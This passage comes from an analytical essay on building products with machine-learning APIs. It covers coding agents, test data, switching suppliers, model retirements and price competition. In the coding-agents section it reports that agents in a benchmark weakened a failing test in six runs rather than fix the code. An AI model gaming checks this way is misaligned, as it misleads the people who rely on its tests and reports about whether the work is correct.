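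Some misuses may be more common than they appear on GitHub. Ben Amor and colleagues found only 30 cases there of programs that poorly handled suppliers' limits on how many requests a customer can send. But in their survey, 31% of the respondents who considered this a misuse said they saw it in most of their projects, the highest share for any misuse. A program with few users seldom reaches the limit, so its developer may never learn that the fault exists. The survey is weak evidence, however, because only 50 of the 421 people invited completed it.

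The researchers also did not measure how often developers misuse ordinary web services, such as those for payments or maps, so the counts cannot show how much harder a machine learning API is to use. The counts don't reflect how much harm the faults did either, since a slow recipe app that nobody uses counts the same as a fire detector that misses a fire.

### Coding agents

By 2026 a developer could hand the integration to a coding agent, a program that uses a general model to write, run and correct code. If agents can call models properly, the developer may not need to know how. The evidence so far is mixed, and most of it concerns much harder jobs than adding translation to an app.

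AI-written code can contain the same kind of mistake as the fridge app. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which draws on project histories, conversations with AI tools and interviews with developers, lists 36 cases in which the code used the wrong API for a feature and 32 in which it sent the wrong parameters to the right API. These cases are not limited to machine-learning services, and because they are counts rather than rates, they don't show whether agents make such mistakes more or less often than people do.

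In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build a complete customer-service agent for a business. Each coding agent received the business's handbooks, transcripts and spreadsheets, a budget for running costs and, in some tasks, a simulated client to question. The researchers then had simulated customers use the finished product and checked whether each one got the right result. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the company's Claude Code tool, passed 23.9% of these tests. Versions that an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2%, but the expert knew the exact rules, which the coding agents had to work out from the records.

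The average also combines very different results. Claude Opus 5 passed 72.8% of the retail tests and 55.9% of the airline tests, but only 5.9% of the banking tests, which made up 35 of the 53 tasks. The banking records contained 2,969 facts, compared with 119 for retail. The agents searched the records for keywords instead of reading them, so they missed many of the bank's rules.

In some tasks the API was faulty, and the agents, like the developers of 2020, missed errors that produced no message. All the agents detected the obvious failure, in which a booking request timed out although the booking had gone through. None noticed that a list of search results continued on another page, even when the marker for the next page appeared in a test. In six runs, all with the same coding tool, the agent responded to a failing test by weakening it.

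These agents had to write their own tests, which may have held them back. But in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents could check their scores while they worked, and the systems they built still rarely matched those that people had designed.

Repairing integration defects has proved difficult too. Tan and colleagues gave a general model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the description of each of their 146 defects, along with the files that a search method had picked out as suspect. The model repaired 17 defects, or about 12%, when the researchers' own search method chose the files, and 9 when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, chose them. Terra was not OpenAI's strongest model, and the researchers scored a single patch for each defect. A coding agent in ordinary use would probably do better, because it can run the software and try again. Suppliers have also released stronger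 models since these experiments.

In the customer-service experiment, Shi and colleagues gave a coding agent one line of expert advice, to sort customers' requests by intent and review the product's actions. Its score on the telecoms tasks rose from 31% to 67%. The agent could evidently build the better design but had not chosen it unprompted. Asking the client questions also seemed to help. Products whose builders asked four or more averaged 0.50 out of 1, against 0.16 for those whose builders asked none, although the better builders may simply have asked more. One agent searched the records three times for a missing memo about a minimum funding amount, attributed the gap to the task itself and submitted its work. The client would have given the figure, $2,500, if asked.

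## What data a developer still has to supply

The $2,500 figure that the coding agent never found was the client's own data, and training on public text would not have supplied it. Software built on a model can use data in three ways, although the forecast was that developers would need none. Training data, such as the labelled photographs of brackets that a parts supplier uploads to Custom Vision, sets the model's parameters. Request data informs a single answer. For example, a hotel's program might send the model a guest's question together with the hotel's cancellation policy, or with a few earlier questions and the replies staff gave. Test data consists of typical inputs with known right answers, which the developer uses to check whether the software is good enough.

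Most developers no longer have to collect training data, because they can use general models. They still have to supply much of the request data, since a model has no access to a hotel's policy, for example, unless someone sends it. They also have to supply almost all of the test data.

### One model for every application

Pretrained single-task services give every customer the same model. *Automatic and Efficient Customization of Neural Networks for ML Applications* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of this on 77 open-source applications that used Google's or Amazon's services to make a decision. One application, Heapsortcypher, sorts photographs of rubbish into things to recycle, compost or donate. If the service mistakes a shirt for a jacket, the application still chooses "donate", but if it mistakes the shirt for paper, the application chooses "recycle". An ordinary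 accuracy score counts these errors equally, although only the second changes the application's decision.

Which errors are harmful also depends on the application. Google's and Microsoft's image services could return more than 10,000 labels, but no application in the study checked more than 54. Of all pairs of applications, 88% had no label in common.

The researchers then retrained open models separately for 57 of the applications, penalising only the errors that would change that application's decision. Wrong decisions fell from 31% of test inputs to 16%. Services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon led to wrong decisions on between 29% and 36% of inputs, depending on the kind of decision. The researchers had spread the test inputs evenly over each application's categories, so the rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

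The applications' developers supplied no pictures for the retraining. The training images came from public collections, and a program worked out from each application's code which labels led to which decision. Retraining an image classifier took 8 to 24 minutes and cost less than a dollar. The shared model had lacked a description of how the application would use its answers. With a general model, the developer can write that description in the prompt, listing clothes under "donate" and paper under "recycle". This would probably close part of the gap, although the experiment did not include a general model.

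### Instructions, examples and documents

Instructions require the least data, and they help most when they contain something the model could not have inferred. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested models that take a text and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option. On a model called Jev, adding a persona, polite phrasing or capital letters changed accuracy by less than two points. Adding a one-line description of each option raised accuracy by 10.7 points where the option names were vague and 25 points where they were invented, but by almost nothing where the names were already clear. For example, a company that uses such a model to route support tickets can explain in one sentence of the prompt that "Falcon" is the billing team's queue, which the model could not infer from the name.

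The next step is to add labelled examples. In Bodner's method, the developer keeps a pool of past texts with their correct labels, and a program copies the ones most similar to each new text into the request. This improved Jev by 5.9 to 11.2 points when the pool held equal numbers of examples for each label. The gain was only 0 to 2.6 points when the pool had the uneven mix of labels found in ordinary records, or came from an earlier period than the test texts. Four of six other decision models improved on texts that were new to the study, but one lost 14.5 points.

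Old records also contain mistakes. When Bodner gave 30% of the examples in the pool plausible but wrong labels, Jev lost 7 points and the six other models lost an average of 12.6. Four of those six did worse than with no examples. With 10% wrong labels, the examples still raised Jev's score by 8.1 points.

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, measured smaller gains from adding examples on GPT-4o-mini, an older general model. With instructions alone, it averaged 74.5% correct across six sets of reasoning and reading questions. Putting 200 examples in every request raised the average to 77.8%, and choosing the five most relevant from a pool of 300 raised it to 78.3%. Almost all the improvement from choosing examples came from three of the six tasks. Elementary maths, for example, rose from 54.5% to 66%. On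 yes-or-no questions about a passage, instructions alone did best, at 90%.

Examples mainly show the model how to do a task. If the answer depends on a fact in the company's own files, the developer can use retrieval, which adds relevant passages from those files to the prompt. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on two private collections at the carmaker BMW. One held 2,168 sections of car manuals, and the other held 3,456 reports of quality problems, full of abbreviations and part numbers. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from these texts, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on more than 10,000 of the pairs. Retrieval needed no training and looked up the five or ten closest passages for each question.

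Retrieval consistently produced more correct answers than fine-tuning. With retrieval, the open-weight LLaMA 3.3-70B also did about as well on the manuals as the more expensive GPT-4o, so having the right passage mattered more than having the better model. The test probably made retrieval look better than it would in practice, because GPT-4o wrote each question from a passage in the collection, whereas real drivers also ask questions that the manual doesn't answer.

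The BMW researchers also estimated the cost of wrong answers. They assumed that a person spends 10 cents' worth of time checking each answer and $1 finding an answer by hand. Suppose a request costs 1 cent and the user looks up the answer by hand after one wrong answer. If the model is right 80% of the time, the average question costs 1 + 10 + 20 = 31 cents. If it is right 5% of the time, the average is $1.06, which is more than the $1 cost of looking up every answer by hand. On the quality reports, a model without retrieval or fine-tuning cost $1.43 a question, partly because the calculation allowed users to retry before giving up.

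With retrieval, the developer also has to maintain the files and the search over them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it. If a hotel leaves last year's cancellation policy in its files, the model will sometimes give guests outdated terms.

### When fine-tuning still pays

Fine-tuning now takes far less computing power. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains an added set hundreds of times smaller. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a small model trained this way on other people's records beat the same model using retrieval without fine-tuning on six of seven tasks, by 3 to 19 points. Its prompts were two to five times shorter.

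The seventh task was to decide which of two papers a user had cited, using only the user's past papers. The untrained model scored 50%, the same as guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 53.6%, retrieval to 54.9% and the two together to 71.6%. Fine-tuning taught the model how to do the task, and retrieval supplied the facts about the user. This may also explain why BMW's results went the other way, since its questions were mostly about facts. Combining the two methods gave the best result on all seven smartphone tasks.

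A fine-tuned small model can also save money on a narrow task with many requests. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) matched much larger ones at assessing transcripts, and at 10,000 transcripts a day it cost 46% to 76% less than an API. But the computer running it costs $134 a day however much it is used. At GPT-4o's implied price of about 2.5 cents a transcript, the API would be cheaper below about 5,400 transcripts a day. The small model also always produced valid JSON, while models given only instructions did so 85% to 95% of the time. That advantage matters less now that suppliers offer a setting that enforces the layout.

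Comparisons like these can be unfair to the general model. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), small fine-tuned models rivalled the strongest general models at identifying how people and things in a text are related. But the general models received only instructions, and might have done better with examples in the prompt.

Most teams do without fine-tuning. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put AI agents into use, and 14 of them used off-the-shelf models without further training. The teams said fine-tuning took a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever the supplier upgraded the model. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time did adapt a model. The researchers found many of the teams through their own contacts, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

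OpenAI has begun to withdraw fine-tuning. In 2025 it was still comparing a standard model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit, according to the software company Tessl. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retiring products, new customers lost access to self-service fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Google's translation service offers fine-tuning, and anyone with the skill can still fine-tune an open-weight model. But developers who keep documents and examples in their own files can use them with the next model, while a fine-tuned model on a supplier's platform can lock them in to that supplier.

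### How many test cases

Whichever method the developer chooses, they need test data to find out whether it worked. The size of the test set depends on how precise the answer has to be. If a system's true accuracy is p and the developer tests it on n randomly chosen cases, the measured accuracy will fall within a margin d of the true figure 95% of the time when

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 is there because 95% of the area under a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0004, or about 460 cases. The table gives case counts for other combinations, rounded up to the next ten.

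| True accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 460 | 1,830 |
| 90% | 140 | 870 | 3,460 |
| 80% | 250 | 1,540 | 6,150 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. At two minutes a case, labelling 460 would take a person about 15 hours, which is manageable for a small company and far less work than building a training set used to be. The labeller still has to understand the subject, and the formula assumes that the cases are a random sample of real inputs and that every label is right.

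Rare cases need more examples. If 2% of the messages to a company contain a threat, a random set of 460 will include about nine, too few to measure how often the software misses one. Overall accuracy can completely hide a failure to catch rare cases. The fine-tuned transcript model marked all 53 cases in one test as a pass, so its score on that question depended only on how many of them deserved a pass.

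Comparing two versions of a prompt is also hard with a small test set. Bodner estimated that 100 to 200 cases would correctly rank two designs 79% to 97% of the time if the gap between them was large, but only 56% to 64% of the time, not much better than chance, if they were nearly tied. The same problem affects published comparisons. Krazius and colleagues used 200 questions per task and found no significant difference between the best method and the runner-up on any of the tasks they could compare.

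Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no test set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trying versions on live users. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to use, and some had spent months collecting and labelling their own. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes a similar dependence on developers' intuition, users' comments and experts' opinions. These methods find faults, but often only after customers have run into them.

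### What published scores leave out

A developer who relies on published scores instead of doing this work may overestimate how consistently a model answers. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), has 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants of a question. The lowest consistency score in the main comparison was 18.6%, although every model there got at least one right answer in nearly every group.

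The 86% does not predict how often an ordinary application will fail. The test consists of questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it contains far more awkward cases than a typical day's work. The single-try score is still the right kind of measure for an application that sends one request and uses the answer. Consistency matters when a developer tries a case once, sees the right answer and assumes it will always work, or when a task needs several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

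An average score also hides which abilities are weak. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of vision, found accuracy of only 4.6% to 27.5% on counting, even as the models' overall scores rose. Model rankings changed from one ability to another, so the best model overall could be the wrong choice for a particular job.

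Published scores are still useful for drawing up a shortlist of models, but a developer whose fridge app has to count eggs would learn little from a model's overall vision score. They would need to test the model on photographs of real fridges, sending each one several times, and should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

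## Whether one supplier can replace another

A developer with a test set can also run it on a competitor's model to find out whether changing supplier is realistic. The competitor may expect requests in another format, but this is now a small problem. A larger problem is that its answers may differ in ways that break the software, even when both companies host the same model. The competitor may also refuse to sell to that developer, though this mostly happens with face recognition and the strongest general models.

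### One request format for many models

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each designed their own request and response formats for single-task services, so a developer who changed supplier had to rewrite some code, and how much depended on the task. Switching translation services took little rewriting, because they take text and return text. Moving JournalBot from Google's sentiment service to Microsoft's would have taken more work, because the two report sentiment in different ways.

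Many suppliers of general models accept requests in Chat Completions, a format that OpenAI designed for its own models and other companies copied. A request names a model and includes the messages so far, each marked with who wrote it, plus optional settings such as a maximum length for the answer. According to TanStack's *OpenAI-Compatible Adapter*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit for web developers, companies that accept the format include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which train their own models, and hosts such as Together and Fireworks. Several programs that run models on a developer's own computer accept it too. A hotel that sends guests' questions to DeepSeek can therefore switch to Together by changing a web address, an access key and the name of the model.

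Some large suppliers still use their own formats. The tool LLM-Rosetta converts requests between formats, and its *API Standards* lists five, including Anthropic's, Google's and a newer one from OpenAI. The formats differ in the layout of the request, how a program proves its identity, and how an answer arrives piece by piece.

Routing services hide most of these differences. A router accepts requests in one format and forwards them to suppliers, and the largest routers offer hundreds of models. With the router from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the developer names the supplier and model in one field, and can switch from an OpenAI model to one from Google or Anthropic by changing that field and the API key. With the router from LLM Stats, the developer names only the model, and the router picks the company that hosts it. This is convenient, but the developer depends on one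 more company and may not notice when the host changes.

Suppliers that accept requests in the same format may not return the same results. Modular, which makes software for running models, warns developers that a compatible API copies only the interface, and that support for particular settings varies. A setting that works with one supplier may have no effect or cause an error with another.

### The same model on different hosts

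Open-weight models should be the easiest case for a buyer, because several companies can sell the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these hosts differ. The researchers used request logs, price lists and timings from the last three months of 2025, all from AI Ping, a routing service that listed 29 suppliers and got most of its requests from within China. They also sent test requests to 18 suppliers to see which formats each accepted. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which had an interest in the result because a router is more useful to customers when hosts differ.

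On average, 12.2 suppliers accepted OpenAI's format for a given model, but only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's. A developer who wrote software for Anthropic's format therefore had less than a third as many suppliers to choose from.

Hosts also reported failures differently. By convention, a web service returns the code 200 when a request succeeds and a code in the 400s or 500s when it fails. Some hosts returned 200 with an empty reply after a failure. A hotel's program would treat the empty reply as an answer and show the guest a blank message, even if it had handled errors correctly with its previous supplier. Li and colleagues give examples but no exact counts, so it is unclear how often a developer would run into this.

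Prices for the popular models were mostly within 5% of the official price, but speed varied much more. Some hosts served over a million requests and were slow on fewer than 0.3% of them, while others served fewer and were slow on nearly 5%. The researchers did not publish the threshold for "slow". Across roughly a million requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced text about 90% faster on average when AI Ping chose the host than it did through its maker's own service. Some hosts also accepted shorter inputs than others, which rules them out for a law firm that sends whole contracts but not for a hotel answering guests' questions.

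Li and colleagues did not check whether the answers were equally good. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) checked this for 19 services that sold gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Thirteen ran it at full precision. The other six stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and usually makes a model faster, but rounds every parameter slightly. Those six scored an average of 5.5 points lower on a set of 500 maths problems. They scored 9 points lower on a harder set of 30 competition problems, a gap of fewer than three problems. Suppliers sold these versions under labels such as "Turbo", "Fast" and "FP8", so a developer who chose "Turbo" for its speed would have got a faster but less accurate model.

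Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, made a larger comparison in November 2026. It tested six open-weight models on computers it controlled, then ran the same tests on 103 paid services offering those models. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of the services scored lower than the firm's own copies by more than chance would explain. The tests covered scientific reasoning, the use of software tools and finding facts in very long inputs. The firm attributes the lower scores to reduced precision, custom code, caps on answer length, and bugs. The margin of error averaged about 4 points, so some of the other 79 services may also perform slightly worse than the firm's copies.

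Roughly three-quarters of the hosts of an open-weight model are probably close substitutes in accuracy. A developer can identify them by running the same test set on each host, but has to repeat the test from time to time because hosts change their software without changing the model's name.

### Models that guess and models that decline

Switching to a different model changes the answers more than switching to a different host. One of the clearest differences between models is what they do when they can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and lets the model decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not get right. It is easier to think of this as a guessing rate.

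| Model | Setting for reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

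A rate of 59% leaves out the questions the model got right, so it does not mean that 59% of all answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the two figures together give rough counts. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 37. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65 right and 17 wrong, more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

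Someone collecting ideas to check later would probably prefer Opus. A pharmacy answering customers' questions would probably prefer Carbon, and could pass any questions Carbon declined to a pharmacist. If the pharmacy then switched to Opus without changing anything else, the software would report no error, but far fewer questions would reach the pharmacist and more customers would get wrong answers.

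A developer can reduce the difference, for example by telling the model to admit when it is unsure or by using retrieval. The test measures recall without such help, so the difference may be smaller in an application with a good document store. A model's behavior can also change with its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high.

### When the supplier replaces the model

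A model's behaviour can also change from one version to the next. OpenAI's guessing rate rose from 50% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon, although Carbon's share of correct answers also rose by 10 points. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, cost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 2 points higher on Artificial Analysis's general index. But it scored 14 points lower on a question-answering test for coding agents, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A developer whose product answers questions about code might well have preferred GPT-6.1 Sol.

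Developers can put off such changes by requesting a dated version of a model, as Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommended, but suppliers eventually shut down dated versions too. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studies what happens then. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Preview versions from OpenAI or Google may get as little as two weeks' notice.

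Kim searched GitHub for code changes in which a project moved off a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had officially retired, and compared their dates with the shutdown dates. Two graduate researchers checked a sample of 300 by hand, and Kim corrected the totals for the false matches they found. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown, and the median delay across all the moves was 39 days.

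| Retired product | Notice, in days | Moves made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

These shares are uncorrected. Longer notice seems to help, but the vision preview is a clear exception, and with 13 retirements in the comparison the pattern could still be chance (p = 0.06). The Assistants API was also a whole system, and having to replace it with new code may have made developers plan ahead.

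The 82% overstates how many products broke. Of the late moves that the two researchers judged genuine, only 40% were repairs to a product in use, and 45% were planned changes whose authors mentioned no fault. Kim's search terms included the error message that a retired model produces, which probably favoured projects that had already failed. But projects that broke and that nobody fixed would not appear.

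Where software did break, users did not always see an error. One application that identified dog breeds began to answer "Golden Retriever" for every dog, because its code caught the error and returned a fixed answer. In some projects, the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted, so developers had to change more than the model's name in the code.

Moving an application to a new model usually took little code. Applications that only sent prompts typically needed 6 new lines, but the 62 fine-tuned applications typically needed 693, because a fine-tuned model does not carry over to a new base model. Routers and similar layers did not lead developers to move earlier. Among projects that already had one, 70% of the moves came after the shutdown, compared with 72% among projects without one. Only 8% of the moves that named a destination went to another supplier.

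Counting lines of code leaves out testing, which can be the larger job for a company with many products. The company behind *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) sells more than a dozen products built on language models, and has had to move them to a new model about every 12 months. Its staff point out that if they test a new model with a prompt written for the old one, they may reject a good model. They therefore have to adapt the prompt for every product before they can compare the models fairly, and finish before the old model is retired.

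Suppliers can't force developers to stop using an open-weight model, since anyone with the necessary computers can keep running it. In Li and colleagues' logs, developers were still using Qwen2.5-72B after Alibaba had released its successors, presumably because it worked and they had already tested it. But open-weight models perform worse than closed ones on hard tasks. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best open-weight model 12 points behind the best closed one on its general index, up from 3 points before. The firm had just changed the index to rely mostly on private tests, which may partly explain why the gap grew.

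### Who is allowed to buy

Face recognition was the first packaged ability that suppliers deliberately withheld from some customers. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using Rekognition's face comparison for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021. In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for approval before using its Face service to identify people, and withdrew features that estimated a person's emotions, age or gender. Developers can still use the service without approval to detect whether a picture contains a face.

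These limits depend on the buyer and the purpose, and most developers still have a choice. A photo-sharing app can still use Rekognition to group pictures of the same person. But its developer could not switch to Google, which decided in 2018 not to offer a general face recognition service, and could switch to Microsoft only if Microsoft approved the application. Police departments would find it much harder to replace one supplier with another than the similar product descriptions suggest.

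The 2026 restrictions apply only to frontier models, the strongest general models at a given time. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer who relied on one of the two Anthropic models lost it for 19 days. With a router, the developer could have quickly sent the same requests to another supplier, but would have had little time to find out how the answers differed.

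Companies also limit first access themselves, sometimes only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a release to selected organisations on the first day, with general customers and the API to follow within days. Google opened access to Gemini 4 more slowly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported at the end of September that only selected users had access. When Carbon followed in October, Google gave it first to selected cyber defenders, according to Levytam's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (2026). Most developers therefore could not buy the two models with the lowest guessing rates in the table above when Artificial Analysis tested them.

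Anthropic's own pause may last longer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Developers can still use the models they already have. The pause matters most to companies whose products depend on the strongest model available, such as makers of coding agents, because they may have to wait or buy from a competitor. Developers who want to translate menus or transcribe meetings can use older or smaller models, which the restrictions on frontier models do not affect.

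## Whether competition pushes prices down to cost

Competition should be most likely to push prices down to cost for simple tasks such as translating menus, where developers can choose among hundreds of models from dozens of suppliers. Prices have fallen. In 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for a model far weaker than one that Google sold for 10 cents per million in 2025. But suppliers' costs have fallen too, so lower prices don't necessarily mean thinner margins. Studies of buyers' behavior suggest that price competition is strongest among companies hosting the same open-weight model. Companies that keep their models' parameters private can still charge several times as much for models with similar test scores.

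### Price wars and the training bill

In Bertrand competition, suppliers with identical products and equal costs undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of producing one more unit. If costs differ, the supplier with the lowest cost can profit by charging just under its nearest rival's cost. A host that spends $1.00 on a unit its rival produces for $1.20 can keep almost 20 cents. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a platform designed to produce roughly this outcome. Inference providers bid to answer users' requests. The lowest bidder that meets a quality threshold wins, and the platform pays it the second-lowest bid. Over many requests, the winner's profit approaches the gap between its own average cost and the next-lowest one, so the margin stays wide if only one provider can do the job cheaply. In the paper's experiments, the margin varied greatly with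 the task and the threshold, and some users would have paid more than they do under ordinary fixed prices.

The calculation so far leaves out training. If training costs F and the supplier sells q units, the average cost of a unit is

F/q + c

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, running it costs $1 per million tokens, and the supplier sells one billion units of a million tokens each. The average cost is then $2 per unit, including $1 for training. If a price war pushes the price down to $1, revenue covers only the cost of running the model, and the supplier loses the $1 billion it spent on training. Selling more at that price does not help, because each extra unit brings in only what it costs to produce.

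| Units sold | Training cost per unit | Average cost per unit | Loss at a price of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | $2.00 | $3.00 | $1 billion |
| 1 billion | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1 billion |
| 10 billion | $0.10 | $1.10 | $1 billion |

A second supplier raises the price each needs to break even and lowers the price each can charge. If both spend $1 billion on training and split the billion units, each must charge $3 to break even, but competition pushes the price towards the running cost, c, of $1. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has no training bill, so it can survive at a price only a little above c. The claim that prices fall to cost can therefore refer to the running cost, which is close to what a host needs to charge, or to the average cost including training, which is close to what the model's maker needs to charge.

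Training costs also vary widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost $340 million to train, with DeepSeek-V3, which cost $5.4 million. Spread over a billion units, that is 34 cents a unit for GPT-4.5 and about half a cent for DeepSeek-V3. Among 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost went with a price about 0.43% higher. In a pure price war, the training cost would not affect the price, because the supplier has already spent the money. But models that cost more to train are usually larger and so cost more to run, which would produce the same pattern, and with only 18 models the link is barely statistically significant.

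### How fast prices have fallen

Du collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and checked them against several sources. These are some of the main ones:

| Date | Model | Supplier | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | $60 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | $30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | $10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | $5 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | $0.14 |
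| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | $0.15 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | $0.10 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | $2 |

Du's headline figure is a 600-fold fall in price from GPT-3, OpenAI's best model of 2020, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, cheap model from Google. That understates the improvement, because Gemini 2.0 Flash beats even GPT-4 on most tests.

Du also fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each of three price bands. Prices halved every 1.10 years among models under 50 cents and every 1.55 years among those between 50 cents and $5. Above $5 there was no clear trend. The fits are weak, explaining 19%, 31% and 3% of the variation in price respectively. Because Du defined the bands by price, models can change bands as their prices fall, so the curves do not follow the same products over time.

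Prices look very different if researchers hold the quality of the answers fixed. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a much faster fall than the average.

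By comparison, prices in Du's cheapest band fell only about 1.9-fold a year. Most of the difference probably comes from suppliers selling better models at similar prices. A buyer who wanted only the quality of two years ago would have saved far more than one who kept buying in the same price band.

Estimates of how fast prices fall for a fixed level of quality vary with the test and the score chosen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. All of these are faster than the halving every two years that people associate with computer chips.

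A fall of this size does not show that models have become a commodity. Suppose a supplier's running cost drops from $1.00 to 10 cents and it cuts its price from $3.00 to 30 cents. Buyers pay a tenth as much, but two-thirds of the price is still margin over running cost. In Bertrand competition the price would have fallen to 10 cents. Even a monopolist would normally cut its price when its running cost falls, because the lower price brings in more buyers.

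Running costs have fallen. According to Du, DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts computation about 18-fold. *The Price of Progress* attributes falling prices to a combination of better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. In an economics paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) warns that lower prices alone do not imply competition between interchangeable products.

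The timing of price cuts is more useful evidence, because a competitor's arrival does not change anyone else's costs. Du finds that the price trend changed most sharply in May 2024, when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 arrived, and concludes that competition then replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The test gives p = 0.005, but Du picked the date with the strongest break and tested it as if it had been chosen in advance, which exaggerates the significance. Only 16 of the prices come from before that date. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 also introduced new technology, so the test can't separate the effect of competition from that of technology.

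A clearer case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. In early 2025, R1 cost 55 cents per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du argues that the higher price must have reflected market power, since no company could profitably charge 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. That assumes DeepSeek was covering its costs, and o1 may also have been a larger model. In Du's figures, the average price of reasoning models was back at $10 by the next quarter, so R1 had not brought down the price of the strongest models for long.

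### Why bills need not fall

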